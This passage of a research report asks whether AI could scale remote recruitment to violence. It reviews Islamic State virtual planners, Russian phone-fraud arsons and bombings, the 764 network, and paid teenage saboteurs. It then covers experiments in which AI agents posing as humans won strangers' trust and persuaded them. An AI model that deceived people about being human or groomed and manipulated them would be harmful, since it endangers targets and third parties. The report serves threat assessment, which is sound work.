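| Australia, January 2014 to December 2017 | 5 of 19 (26%) | Sustained online guidance, with no physical connection to the group |

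The American definition is the loosest of the three. It includes a case in which Hussain's main contribution was religious approval for an attack someone else had thought of. Counts can also miss planners whose encrypted messages nobody recovered, which is one reason to read the European figure as a minimum.

These figures don't measure how often coaching worked, because they leave out the people who ignored a planner, refused or drifted away. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman report that Indian intelligence officials believed a single planner, Yusuf al-Hindi, was in touch with more than 800 Indians, which hints at how many such people there may have been. Estimating how likely a conversation with a planner was to lead to violence would require knowing the outcomes of all those conversations.

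### From Raqqa to Khorasan

Plots coached online became much rarer after 2016. Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, attributes this to the killing of leading planners and to Islamic State's loss of territory, which made it less attractive to recruits. The method then spread to less centralised networks, including Islamic State Khorasan Province, the group's branch in Afghanistan.

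*The Islamic State's Khorasan Province* (Krause, 2025) identifies seven plots in Europe between 2020 and 2024 with plausible evidence of a real connection to this branch. None succeeded. The branch's operatives in Afghanistan, and intermediaries in countries such as Turkey and Iran, mostly guided sympathisers through the messaging app Telegram. The people involved came overwhelmingly from Central Asian and North Caucasian diasporas. Krause excludes the 2024 plot against a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna because prosecutors struggled to prove the alleged link, though Lawfare lists it among the branch's plots.

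The branch's deadliest attacks abroad suggest that remote contact works better with physical support. Gunmen killed more than 130 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. One of the attackers said in an interrogation video that an online preacher had recruited him through Telegram and offered him money. A statement made in custody is weak evidence, however, and Dass thinks existing networks in Russia probably contributed significantly. Two months earlier, suicide bombers struck Kerman, in Iran. One had reportedly found the group through Telegram, but he then trained at a camp in Afghanistan.

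Since then the branch has been relatively quiet abroad but has flourished online, according to The Soufan Center (2026). Albanian Daily News' *Counter-terrorism Operation Disrupted Islamic State Khorasan Province Activities* (2026) reports that Europol, eight European agencies and the FBI spent a week in June 2026 targeting its European networks. RANE's *The Islamic State's Enduring Threat to the West* (2025) found that Islamic State fighters overseas still sometimes guided attackers, but judged the group as a whole far less able to mount operations abroad than in the mid-2010s. Zelin (2026) describes how the organisation now has regional offices that move money, expertise and attack planning between theatres, which should make it harder to disrupt by killing a few planners in one city.

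### Did contact with a planner help attackers succeed?

Dass examined 57 virtually directed plots from 2014 to 2020 and found that 89% failed. About six succeeded, most of them with simple methods. *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* found that virtually planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than attacks by foreign fighters, as one would expect if training and combat experience matter.

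A more relevant comparison is between people who had remote contact with the group and people who had none. *By Order of the Islamic State* (Olde, 2018), a master's thesis on plots in Western Europe, found that plotters who interacted more closely with Islamic State made more complex plans and succeeded less often. Planners may have encouraged recruits to attempt things beyond their ability, and their messages may also have drawn the attention of intelligence agencies.

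The largest study, Whittaker's *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States*, uses court documents, news reports and earlier research to build case files on 231 people who had acted in support of the group since 2012. Only 29% of them had plotted an attack, while 49% had joined the group abroad or tried to. Whittaker counted plotters as successful if their attack went ahead, whether or not anyone died, and travellers if they reached Islamic State territory. People who helped others counted as successful if the plot they supported succeeded. By these standards, 39% succeeded.

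People who interacted with fellow believers online had 0.35 times the odds of success of those who did not. Since a little over four-fifths of the sample did so, the success rates work out at very roughly 34% for those who interacted online and 60% for the rest. People who learned about or planned their activity online had 0.19 times the odds of success of everyone else. Online planning still predicted failure when Whittaker controlled for online contacts, encryption and whether the person had acted alone.

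Easier detection probably explains much of this. Those with online contacts had 2.40 times the odds of arrest and 6.04 times the odds of already being known to the security services. Many advertised their views. Heather Coffman, for example, put pictures of armed men and Islamic State's flag on her Facebook profile, and the FBI sent an undercover agent to talk to her.

These results don't isolate the effect of coaching, though. Whittaker counted all online contact with fellow believers, most of whom were not planners. He also counted contact with undercover agents, because the suspect believed they were genuine. Someone whose only online ally was an FBI agent was therefore counted as having an online network, despite having almost no chance of success. People who reached Syria left fewer court records, and Whittaker recorded online activity as absent when information was missing, so some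 successful travellers may have been more active online than the data suggest.

Another confounder is the type of attack. Lone actors with no outside support had 2.72 times the odds of success, and several of them seem to have attacked on the spur of the moment, with little preparation for anyone to notice. The study can't rule out that a planner might have improved the chances of someone who would have spent months preparing anyway, but it provides no evidence that online contact made Islamic State's supporters more effective overall.

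As in the earlier study of lone actors, online contact rarely replaced contact in person. Those with an online network had 6.95 times the odds of also having an offline one. Friends, relatives or local associates may have done some of what a planner seemed to do alone.

### Inept coaches, inept recruits

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, argued in 2017 that virtual planning was much less formidable than its reputation suggested, mainly because a planner thousands of miles away could not judge whether a recruit was capable, sane or discreet, and could do little if the recruit was not. Lutchman was mentally ill, had apparently stopped taking his medication and had no money. FBI informants gave him the $40 he needed for a machete and other supplies.

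Mueller also thought that urging someone to stab people may motivate them but adds hardly anything that propaganda does not. Planners could be gullible too. Looking for a partner for Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, a former national guardsman in Virginia, al-Sudani introduced him to an FBI informant. In five of the seven American cases that Mueller reviewed, the recruit was dealing with at least one informant or undercover agent as well as a planner. The only people who died in those seven cases were some of the attackers.

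Mueller attributes much of this to how the parties met. Encryption can hide a conversation once it has started, but a planner and a recruit who don't know each other usually have to make contact somewhere open, where police can also be looking. Recruits also often announced their intentions, a form of leakage that made them easier for police to find.

The usual reply is that coaching can be worthwhile for the group even if a great many plots fail. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman call the approach "low-cost, high-reward", since the group loses little when a plot fails and one success can kill people and bring publicity. Mueller himself accepts that planners probably contributed to one success, the murder of an elderly priest in northern France in 2016. Dass adds the 2017 Stockholm attack, whose perpetrator received guidance through messaging apps. Even foiled plots take up police time. French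 authorities foiled 17 in 2016, and Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens report that Kassim is thought to have orchestrated more than half of them.

Not all the plots were amateurish. *Operation Silves*, a study of a 2017 plot to bomb a passenger plane leaving Sydney, reports that the plot ran for more than six months before a foreign intelligence partner alerted Australian authorities. Islamic State operatives had guided the plotters remotely and sent them bomb components by post. But two of the plotters had a brother who was an Islamic State commander, so the group did not have to win the trust of strangers. Australian police were also confident that airport security would have found the device.

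Mueller and his critics are partly answering different questions. The average plot was poor, as Mueller says, and not every conversation with a planner was a near miss, but the harm comes from the exceptions.

### What police stings add

In a sting, undercover officers or informants pose as fellow extremists and wait to see how far a suspect will go. They are patient handlers with a budget, local knowledge and the option of meeting in person. Stings are therefore useful evidence of what a handler can get a suspect to do, even though these handlers aim to prevent attacks.

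Undercover operations show that a false identity can hold up for a long time, and that some people will make serious preparations with someone they have only recently met. Jalloh first met the informant in April 2016 and tried to obtain a weapon for an attack within about three months. Zammit originally counted a 2016 plot, also aimed at Anzac Day, as virtually planned because the perpetrator had received instructions from abroad. He removed it when the sentencing revealed that both overseas contacts were undercover police, whom the plotter had evidently believed to be genuine.

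The central question in research on entrapment is how far a sting creates a crime rather than revealing an existing intent to commit one. In American law, a defendant can plead entrapment if the government induced the crime and the defendant was not already disposed to commit it. Courts seldom have to decide this in terrorism cases, because most defendants plead guilty. Of the 197 people in Whittaker's sample whose prosecutions were public, 60% had pleaded guilty and 13% had been convicted at trial. Research based on prosecutions also misses many cases in which the handler failed, because a suspect who walks away from an undercover officer may leave no court file.

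Predisposition to violence varied a good deal between cases. Justin Sullivan, a North Carolina teenager who planned a mass shooting with both Hussain and an undercover FBI employee, had already murdered an elderly neighbour, so it is hard to argue that either of them made him violent. Lutchman's predisposition is less clear, because although he had posted in praise of violent jihad, a planner proposed the attack and informants provided companionship and money.

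Police try to make the arrest before anyone gets hurt, so a sting can establish that a person agreed to an attack and prepared for it, but not that the person would have killed. Garland is an exception, because the attack went ahead. An undercover FBI agent had been in touch with at least one of the gunmen and had written "Tear up Texas" a few days earlier. On the day of the attack, one of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas, reportedly Hussain. The FBI could not read them, so it remains unclear whether Hussain directed the attack or encouraged men who had already decided to carry it out.

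### Which limits could AI remove?

The planners were short of people and limited to the languages they spoke. AI could ease both constraints by keeping up far more conversations in far more languages. The Blackburn schoolboy's role suggests that much of the work required persistence more than expertise. But when air strikes killed the most experienced planners, the group lost their contacts and reputations as well as their labour.

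The planners' authority is harder to automate. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens think it came partly from living in Islamic State territory, where planners could present themselves as real members of the organisation. An AI agent would have to fake this connection, as undercover police have done successfully, at least with people who wanted to believe them.

Other limits came from the recruits, and more labour would not remove them. Many recruits were unstable, indiscreet or incompetent, and some lost their nerve. An AI agent might spend more time with each of them, but like a planner in Raqqa, it would have only the information they chose to give it. The supply of recruits mattered too. Whittaker cites estimates of 46,000 to 70,000 Islamic State sympathisers on Twitter in late 2014, and of fewer than 3,000 readily discoverable accounts a year or so later, after the company's crackdown. A war,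 a self-declared state and a famous propaganda operation had attracted these sympathisers, and an operator with none of these would find far fewer willing people.

The police imposed the remaining limit, which is the hardest to project. If AI allowed a group to start ten times as many plots and 89% still failed, the six or so successes in Dass's data would become about 60. But the failure rate could rise, because every extra conversation is another chance for a recruit to report it or turn out to be an undercover officer. It could also fall if the police had more suspects than they could follow.

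## How do recruiters get people to commit violence without converting them to a cause?

Islamic State's planners mostly coached people who already shared the group's aims. But in Russia, Ukraine and western Europe, strangers online or on the phone have used lies, threats or offers of money to get people with no commitment to a cause to burn buildings, carry bombs and shoot teenagers. These recruiters don't need to change anyone's beliefs, so they skip a stage at which many attempts would otherwise fail.

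### Deception: Russia's phone-fraud arsons

In August 2022 a 65-year-old Moscow woman set fire to a senior military official's BMW. Meduza's *Arson by proxy* reports that phone fraudsters had talked her into borrowing money, sending it to them and then burning the car, which they said would help Russian soldiers. She shouted pro-Ukrainian slogans as police arrested her, and anti-war Telegram channels celebrated, but her relatives said she supported the war.

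Mediazona, an independent Russian news outlet, published the fullest count of such cases in *The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer* (2025). It found 187 attacks organised by fraudsters between the start of the full-scale war in Ukraine and early 2025. Over the same period, arson in protest at the war almost disappeared.

| Year | Attacks organised by phone fraudsters | Attacks in protest at the war |
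|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 71 |
| 2023 | 89 | 21 |
| 2024 | 92 | 1 |

The attacks came in waves, with at least 37 between 29 July and 3 August 2023 and 65 between 13 and 27 December 2024. The second number is roughly consistent with the 55 such crimes that Russia's Interior Ministry recorded from 18 to 26 December, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Police Arrest 44 Amid Wave of Arson Attacks* (2024). The total of 187 seems to leave out at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the March 2024 presidential election, since only 27 of the 92 attacks it includes from 2024 fell outside the December wave.

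The callers usually took a target's savings first. They posed as bank staff, police or officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and then persuaded some of the people they had robbed that an attack would help the authorities catch criminals and recover the money. So most targets thought they were on the side of the state. Among those convicted, Mediazona found nobody with a clear anti-war position, and character references in court described several as patriots. "I didn't want to hurt anyone or kill anyone," a 66-year-old woman told the court that sentenced her to ten years. When the story failed to convince someone, callers turned to threats, so deception and blackmail are not always easy to separate.

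Eleven of the first 16 targets were over 55, Meduza reported. By the December 2024 wave, the suspects also included people aged 17, 18, 20 and 21, according to Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions*.

Persuading them took many calls, and several callers often worked on the same person. One 82-year-old spoke to the fraudsters 155 times in nine days. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St. Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years* reported that a 76-year-old woman in St Petersburg received hundreds of calls in a month before she set fire to a parked minivan.

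Other people sometimes knew what was happening and couldn't stop it. One woman's son stood in her way and told her the callers were frauds, but she pushed past him. Another woman told her boss that she was working with the FSB, and didn't believe him when he said she had been deceived. These cases suggest that a relative or colleague who learns of a plan through leakage may not be able to prevent it. But the court records cover only attacks that went ahead or nearly did, so cases in which a relative talked the person out of it are usually missing from Mediazona's count.

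Most of the violence was against property. Mediazona could establish the charges in 132 cases:

- 79 were for damaging property
- 28 were for terrorism
- 21 were for hooliganism
- two were for attempted murder
- one was for damaging a memorial
- one was for attempting to attack a police officer.

Defendants charged with terrorism had done essentially the same things as people who received suspended sentences, so the charge does not show that they were more dangerous. Many attacks achieved very little, and most of the first 16 caused no damage.

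These cases come to light almost at once because the attackers make no effort to hide. They tend to act in daylight, in front of cameras and guards, and often with the caller still on the line. The callers are much harder to trace, and verdicts usually refer to them as unidentified persons. Commercial fraud centres in Ukraine seem to be involved, but Mediazona could not establish who had directed them to organise arson, and the Ukrainian authorities publicly distance themselves from the calls. In *Scammers, Saps, and Saboteurs* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the researcher Harry Stevens argues that Ukrainian government agents very likely carried out or assisted the campaign, partly because it takes so much labour, but adds that nobody can confidently attribute any single attack to them.

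### How many people did the fraudsters call?

Nobody knows how many people recruiters try to deceive, so nobody can say how often the deception works. A survey on phone fraud suggests how large the number could be. *С начала года 63% россиян столкнулись с попытками телефонного мошенничества* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Ведомости, reports that 63% of Russians had personally faced attempted phone fraud in roughly the first seven months of 2026, down 25 percentage points from 2025. But the security company Kaspersky put the 2025 share at only about half.

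The recruiters' success rate depends on how many people callers asked to attack something, which might be a few hundred or many thousands. Dividing the 92 attacks of 2024 by half of Russia's population, about 70 million people, would give one attack for every 760,000 people called. That is far too low to be a success rate, because almost all phone fraudsters want only money and never mention arson. Mediazona says only that most people who lose their savings break off contact at that point. The Moscow Times (2026) reports the FSB's claim that it prevented the extortion of 6,193 people deceived by false FSB officers in 2025, but that figure concerns theft. Neither report narrows the range much.

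### From fires to bombs

The evidence since January 2025 is less systematic. In May 2026, Stevens still relied on the total of 187. Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, Russian journalists writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, refer to thousands of arrests, but they give no count and include people who threw paint at buildings.

The cases have become more dangerous. In August 2025 the FSB accused Ukraine of using elderly women to deliver explosives, and three of the women reportedly said fraudsters had taken their savings, according to The Moscow Times (2025). That December, police in the southern town of Volgodonsk stopped a 16-year-old girl near the city hall and found a bomb in her rucksack that would almost certainly have killed her if it had exploded. According to CEPA, callers posing as the FSB had frightened her for several days, and she believed she was taking money to a corrupt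 official as part of a government operation.

Two bombings in Moscow did kill people. The first, on 24 December 2025, killed two police officers and the bomber, a young man who Stevens says appears to have been following a phone fraudster's orders. The Kyiv Independent's *Moscow blast kills 2 Russian police officers tied to Ukrainian POW abuse* (2025) cites sources in Ukrainian military intelligence who said the officers had taken part in torturing prisoners of war. Both accounts could be true, but it is still unclear whether the bomber knew what he was doing. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Police officer killed in apparent suicide bombing at Moscow station* (2026) reported that the second bombing, in February 2026, killed an officer and the bomber outside a railway station. Stevens counts this one as a fraud case too.

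The clearest case of a deceived person killing someone face to face came on 13 March 2026. Meduza's *A Russian soccer player murdered a woman after phone scammers tricked him* (2026) reports that a 20-year-old footballer entered a Moscow flat to break open a safe. Investigators say callers posing as police had been in contact with him for more than a month and had threatened him with prosecution. The callers had also persuaded the owner's 16-year-old daughter to let him in. When the owner came home and tried to stop him, he beat and stabbed her to death. In an interrogation video, he says the callers told him to kill her. But a suspect in custody has reason to shift the blame, and the events would also fit a robbery that became a killing. There is weaker sourcing for a similar attempt the next day. Nasha Niva relays a Telegram channel's report that a student attacked a 59-year-old woman with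 a hammer before the woman's relatives overpowered the student.

### Blackmail and status: The Com and 764

The Com is a loose set of online groups whose members, mostly young people, gain status by causing harm. Bradley Cadenhead, an American high school dropout, founded its most notorious offshoot, 764. He is now serving an 80-year sentence for child pornography and sexual offences, but the group still operates, according to Fortune.

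Members of 764 befriend teenagers on popular platforms and then coerce them into increasingly sexual and violent behaviour. Most of the harm falls on the teenagers themselves. They comply out of fear and shame, because the abusers hold material they can threaten to release. ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025) reports that some victims were as young as nine and that there could be thousands of victims around the world.

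The members who coerce others want status or notoriety. David Scott, then head of the FBI's Counterterrorism Division, said that more violence raises a member's stature in these groups. A 24-year-old man in Arkansas plotted to murder a 14-year-old girl who had begun to resist his demands. When he pleaded guilty, he said he had thought killing her would improve his standing in 764. In Italy, authorities said a 15-year-old boy had planned a murder to become notorious online.

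Sometimes the same person is both a victim and an offender. In 2024 police in Vernon, Connecticut, arrested a girl, a former honours student, for conspiring with a 764 follower overseas to direct bomb threats at her own town. Her devices held incriminating evidence and evidence that she had been harmed.

In the reported cases, coerced teenagers mostly hurt themselves or made threats, while the people who planned to kill wanted admiration. A handful of news reports can't establish that as a rule. In remote grooming, blackmail gives an operator a hold over someone, but that hold may not be strong enough to make the person kill. Status may be a stronger motive for killing, but it requires an audience whose opinion the person values, which a lone AI agent posing as a friend could not provide.

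The violence reaches strangers. Wegter, the EU's Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, told the Associated Press about stabbings linked to these networks, including one in which a young person attacked an elderly person "for no reason whatsoever". German prosecutors brought 123 charges, including murder, against a 20-year-old they believe is a leading member of 764.

Cases come to light slowly because members communicate in encrypted groups and blackmail victims have strong reasons to keep quiet. In May 2025, the FBI had more than 250 investigations open, with at least one in each of its 55 field offices. An ABC News review of court cases found at least 15 people arrested over the previous few years whom prosecutors had linked to 764. In June and July 2026, police from nine European countries ran a campaign against The Com and found about 4,340 web addresses connected with it. The exact size of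 the network is still unclear, and the counts of investigations and web addresses don't show how many attacks there have been.

### Payment: teenagers hired for gangs

Recruiters can offer money, which is the simplest motive and has led to the least ambiguous killings. In March 2025, a teenage boy in Stockholm shot at a group of friends from behind as they left a gym, killing 16-year-old Rio Berg and wounding another boy. Detectives told Berg's mother that her son had been in the wrong place. Swedish investigators say someone had recruited the shooter to kill.

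ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026) describes the shooting as part of what the police call "violence as a service", in which criminal gangs use games and messaging apps to hire people, some only 13, to carry out attacks. Europol set up the Grimm task force in 2025 to combat it. By June 2026 the task force had made nearly 300 arrests in 11 European countries and identified more than 15,000 online accounts and more than 1,500 people linked to these crimes. Most of these people were suspects and their associates.

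Catherine De Bolle, who led Europol until May 2026, called the arrangement "a cheap build-your-own contract killer scheme". That is a fair description of the Stockholm case, where the boy needed no skill, only the willingness to pull a trigger. His carelessness about whom he shot made the killing no less deadly. But he also needed a gun, which someone in Sweden presumably had to supply. The gangs have weapons, money and a reputation that makes their promises of payment and threats of punishment believable. An operator with only an AI agent would have to find substitutes for all of these.

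### Payment: disposable saboteurs

States at war also recruit people with money. Russia has detained at least 240 people under 18 over sabotage or terrorist attacks since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, according to Mediazona's *Teenage saboteurs* (2026). Law enforcement attributed 205 of these cases to money. Only six of the teenagers acted under the influence of fraudsters, and five said they opposed the war.

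Most of the teenage recruits set fire to equipment beside railway lines, for promised payments starting at about $130. The clients, often Ukrainian intelligence officers and occasionally Russian ones, disguise the job as petty crime, so the teenager may never think of himself as a saboteur. Recruitment also spreads through friends. A 16-year-old in Krasnoyarsk brought in 11 more people, and the group carried out 17 arson attacks across Russia. Police uncovered the group when two members travelled to a military airfield to burn fighter jets, for which the client had reportedly promised $800,000 per jet.

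The police catch most of the teenagers after their first job, and those who try for the largest rewards usually say they never received them. The longest sentence Mediazona found for attacks on railways or communications was nine years, for boys who had been 15 at the time, yet such arrests still happen every month.

The FSB's branch in Sverdlovsk region ran what it called a social experiment, offering work that included sabotage. It said that within three hours it had found ten people who would do any job for money. The agency benefits from making the danger look large, and we can't tell what share of people were willing without knowing how many saw the offer. But the result suggests that recruiters who can pay may not need a long friendship or a sophisticated agent to find someone.

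Ukrainian police accuse Russia of running a similar campaign in Ukraine. *Four arsonists were exposed in Kirovohrad and Odesa regions*, from Ukraine's Prosecutor General's Office, describes a 25-year-old who burned a van for 4,000 hryvnias (less than $100). Arsonists burned 352 military vehicles in 2024, most of them on Russian orders, according to NikVesti's *82 arson attacks took place in 2024 in the Odesa region*. The police attributed only nine terrorist acts to Russian recruiters that year, Babel reports.

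The mix has since shifted toward more serious violence. In the part of 2025 covered by *Since start of year, 44 terrorist attacks and 128 arsons* (2025), there was roughly one terrorist attack for every three arsons of service members' vehicles, although police stopped 21 of the 44 attacks at the planning stage. Partway through 2026, police had recorded more than 30 terrorist attacks that year and 11 poisonings of military personnel. They also counted six contract killings of soldiers arranged through Telegram, one of which they prevented, according to *Russia is recruiting girls to kill soldiers* (2026). All these figures come from one side in a war, and the categories may not match from year to year, but differences in counting probably don't explain all of such a large rise.

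Recruits often start with errands and move on to arson and then to attacks on people. This gradual escalation may partly replace ideology, since each task makes the next seem like a smaller step, and a recruit who has already committed a crime is easier to threaten. Russian handlers have also killed their own recruits. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, said that in February 2025 a 15-year-old posing as a courier carried a bomb built by another recruit to a National Guard unit in Kharkiv region, where the handlers set it off remotely, killing him and a soldier. A Ukrainian intelligence officer told New Lines magazine that Russian services regard such people as "one-time" assets.

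The Ukrainian authorities say they find the perpetrator every time. When they announced this, the SSU and the police had identified 497 people since 2024. Even if the claim is exaggerated, it fits the Russian pattern, in which the recruits are jailed or killed while the recruiters remain out of reach.

### Does this show that the threat can scale?

These cases show that remote recruitment can produce many more attacks than Islamic State's virtual planners managed. Dass counted 57 virtually directed plots in seven years. Using ordinary telephones and a lot of staff, the phone fraudsters organised more than that in two weeks of December 2024, though the acts were far less serious.

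A lack of labour partly held recruiters back, and AI could supply that labour. Stevens notes that callers must speak the language well enough to pass for officials, and expects AI to reduce the need for such speakers. Some recruitment is already partly automated. Russia's Investigative Committee said that recruiters had drawn in young arsonists through dating bots on Telegram, according to the Izvestia report *В СК рассказали о вовлечении молодежи в теракты через боты знакомств* (Ревтов, 2026). But a bot is any automated account, and the report doesn't show that these used a language model.

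It is less clear whether the methods would work in other countries. Soldatov and Borogan think Russians obey people posing as FSB officers because decades of repression have taught them that refusal is dangerous. Stevens gives more weight to trust in the state, citing a September 2024 survey in which 63% of Russians said the security organs should be trusted. Stevens doubts that a fake official would be as effective with Americans. But the SSU reported a case in Ukraine, where two men in Zaporizhzhia burned or tried to burn public facilities after Russian agents approached them as women seeking romance and then as Ukrainian security officers. Russia and Ukraine are at war, which makes secret missions easier to believe in. Criminals in peaceful countries have tricked millions of people out of money but are not known to have organised waves of arson, though few of them have had any reason to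 try.

### Why arson is a poor guide to killing

A lie can make an act seem less serious to the person doing it. Someone who sets fire to a doorway can believe that the building is empty, the damage is minor and officers are waiting to step in. Stabbing a person is much harder to misrepresent. The recruit has to accept that killing is justified, or be too frightened to refuse, and then has to go through with it.

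Only two of Mediazona's 132 cases involved attempted murder, but this is weak evidence that targets would refuse to kill. The callers mostly asked for arson, so attempted murders would be rare whether or not killing is hard to induce. A real test would require data on how many people were told to kill and how many of them went through with it. The two incidents in Moscow in March 2026 indicate that at least one person may have.

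Recruiters can use a bomb without persuading anyone to kill, because the courier need not know what is in the bag. This use of deception is the most worrying development in these cases. But someone must make the bomb and get it to the courier, and each extra participant adds to the risk of exposure. Stevens takes the recent bombings as a sign that the callers are now working with networks inside Russia, which a person with a grudge and an AI agent would not have.

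Arson can also serve its purpose even when it does little damage. If the aim is to frighten the public and embarrass the government, a scorched door on the evening news is enough. An operator who wants a particular person dead gains nothing from a failed attempt, which may also lead the police to protect the victim.

The Stockholm cases and the contract killings in Ukraine are therefore better evidence on remotely organised murder than the 187 arsons. The recruits in those cases apparently knew what they were being hired to do, and some of them did it. Gangs or intelligence services backed them and could pay recruits, arm them and replace those they lost.

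## Can AI win a stranger's trust and change what they believe or do?

An operator with an AI agent but no money, weapons or organisation would have to rely on conversation. Experiments show that an AI can win people's trust, change their opinions and get them to do small favours. But researchers have mostly measured these outcomes separately, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next.

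### Winning trust

The experiment closest to remote grooming is about fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, in which criminals spend weeks befriending someone online and then steer them into a fake investment. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust. The researchers tested whether software could do that job.

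The researchers enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community, and 22 completed the study. The volunteers knew they were taking part in research on how people form relationships online, and expected to text two people on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes each a day for a week. One partner was a person recruited from the university and given six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent posing as a person. Both followed a seven-day plan adapted from scammers' methods, but kept the conversation friendly and not romantic. The researchers told the volunteers about the AI only after the study was over.

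At the end of the week, still believing that both partners were human, the volunteers filled in questionnaires about each of them and reported more overall trust in the AI. If they had trusted both partners equally, a gap this large would appear by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The AI also scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online settings, but chance could explain those two differences. The volunteers sent the AI 70 to 80% of their messages. On the last day each partner asked them to install a harmless phone app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

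With a sample of 22, the finding on trust is better supported than the finding on the favour. Every volunteer rated both partners, so differences in how trusting people are in general largely cancel out. But only about ten volunteers (46%) did the favour for the AI, and four (18%) did it for the human. On an exact test for paired answers, that gap would pass the usual 5% threshold only if all four who did the favour for the human also did it for the AI. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred one of them.

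The comparison also depends on the human partners. Gressel and colleagues point out that they chatted as part of their regular work and had neither a scammer's experience nor a scammer's fear of punishment. A committed extremist might also try harder than they did. So the experiment is good evidence that an AI can hold a stranger's trust for a week, but poor evidence that it is two and a half times as good as a human at exploiting that trust. The experiment also left out the stage at which most approaches probably fail, because the volunteers had agreed to talk every day, while a real target can stop replying.

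A larger study supports the result on trust. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students at German universities spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions. Their partners' answers were written in advance, either by real students or by a language model playing invented ones. When the questions were emotional and the students thought they were talking to a person, they felt closer to the AI than to the humans, apparently because the model's invented characters revealed more about themselves. The AI answers came from a model available in early 2024 and could not respond to anything the student had written, so creating a sense of closeness may not take much skill.

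All 145 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that once a victim trusted the operator, senior staff took over to get the money. They considered this stage too important and unpredictable to leave to junior workers. An operator who wants violence would have to make a much harder request, with or without senior staff to take over.

### Does trust survive the suspicion that it's a machine?

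Several volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment briefly doubted that their AI partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. Nearly all of them dismissed the doubt. When the agent forgot one person's name and introduced itself to someone a second time, people accepted ordinary excuses. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, but some volunteers may have had suspicions they were too polite, or too fond of their partner, to pursue.

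People also become attached to chatbots they know are machines. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, telling students their partner was an AI reduced closeness but did not eliminate it. Students who were told this also wrote shorter answers, which suggests they made less effort.

The best evidence on longer contact comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 talked to it only once. They adjusted an open-weight model to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. People who talked to the more relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations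 ended. Across all versions, this sadness grew by about 2 points a week, though most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

But the warmer versions' lead over the colder ones on how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4. People also came to feel less understood by the AI. Users may therefore keep wanting a companion that they enjoy less and less, which would help an operator who needs the relationship to last for months. These effects are modest, though, and the most intensely friendly versions were less appealing than the moderate ones. The subject of the conversation affected reliance on the AI more than its warmth did. People who discussed personal and emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, while a warmer model added only 2.7 points.

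Attachment can be much stronger among people who choose a companion chatbot for themselves. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) examines what happened when the company behind Replika, a popular companion app, abruptly removed erotic role-play. About half of the app's users considered themselves to be in romantic relationships with their chatbots, and some mourned the change. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how far chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, cites similar grief on an online forum for people with AI partners when developers replaced the underlying models. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that labeling a chatbot as artificial does not prevent such attachment, because people can form a close bond with a chatbot they know is artificial.

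These users hadn't discovered a deception, though, because their app was openly artificial. A target who finds out that a friend of three months is a machine will also realize that somebody has been lying, and may wonder why. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," one volunteer wrote after the WhatsApp experiment. The experiment ended there, so it didn't measure whether the volunteer would have kept talking to the agent or taken its advice. An operator could avoid this risk by admitting from the start that the agent is an AI, but the target would then feel somewhat less close to it.

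### Changing beliefs

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern ordinary politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking for about nine minutes. The most persuasive of the well-known models moved opinion almost 12 points more than it moved among people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after participants talked to one of the models, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

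Tailoring messages to the individual, often the focus of fears about AI persuasion, added only 0.43 points on average and never as much as one point. Models were more persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts or factual-sounding claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. With extra training, a small open-weight model matched or beat a much larger commercial model from 2024 at persuasion.

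The personalisation result counts against the idea that an agent would succeed by finding exactly the right words for each person. But the researchers gave the models only people's opinions, their reasons for holding them, and basic facts such as age and political party. A groomer who has listened to someone for months knows about their humiliations and debts, and can use that knowledge for more than choosing arguments.

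AI also persuades better than skilled people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared frontier models with human persuaders on British policy issues and found that none of the humans reliably beat the AI. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than random members of the public, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

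This advantage came from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. An agent that poses as a person to groom someone has to text like a person. The agent in the WhatsApp experiment wrote short messages and delayed its replies. A covert agent would therefore lose much of what makes AI unusually persuasive, but it would still be about as persuasive as a trained debater and could talk to many people at once.

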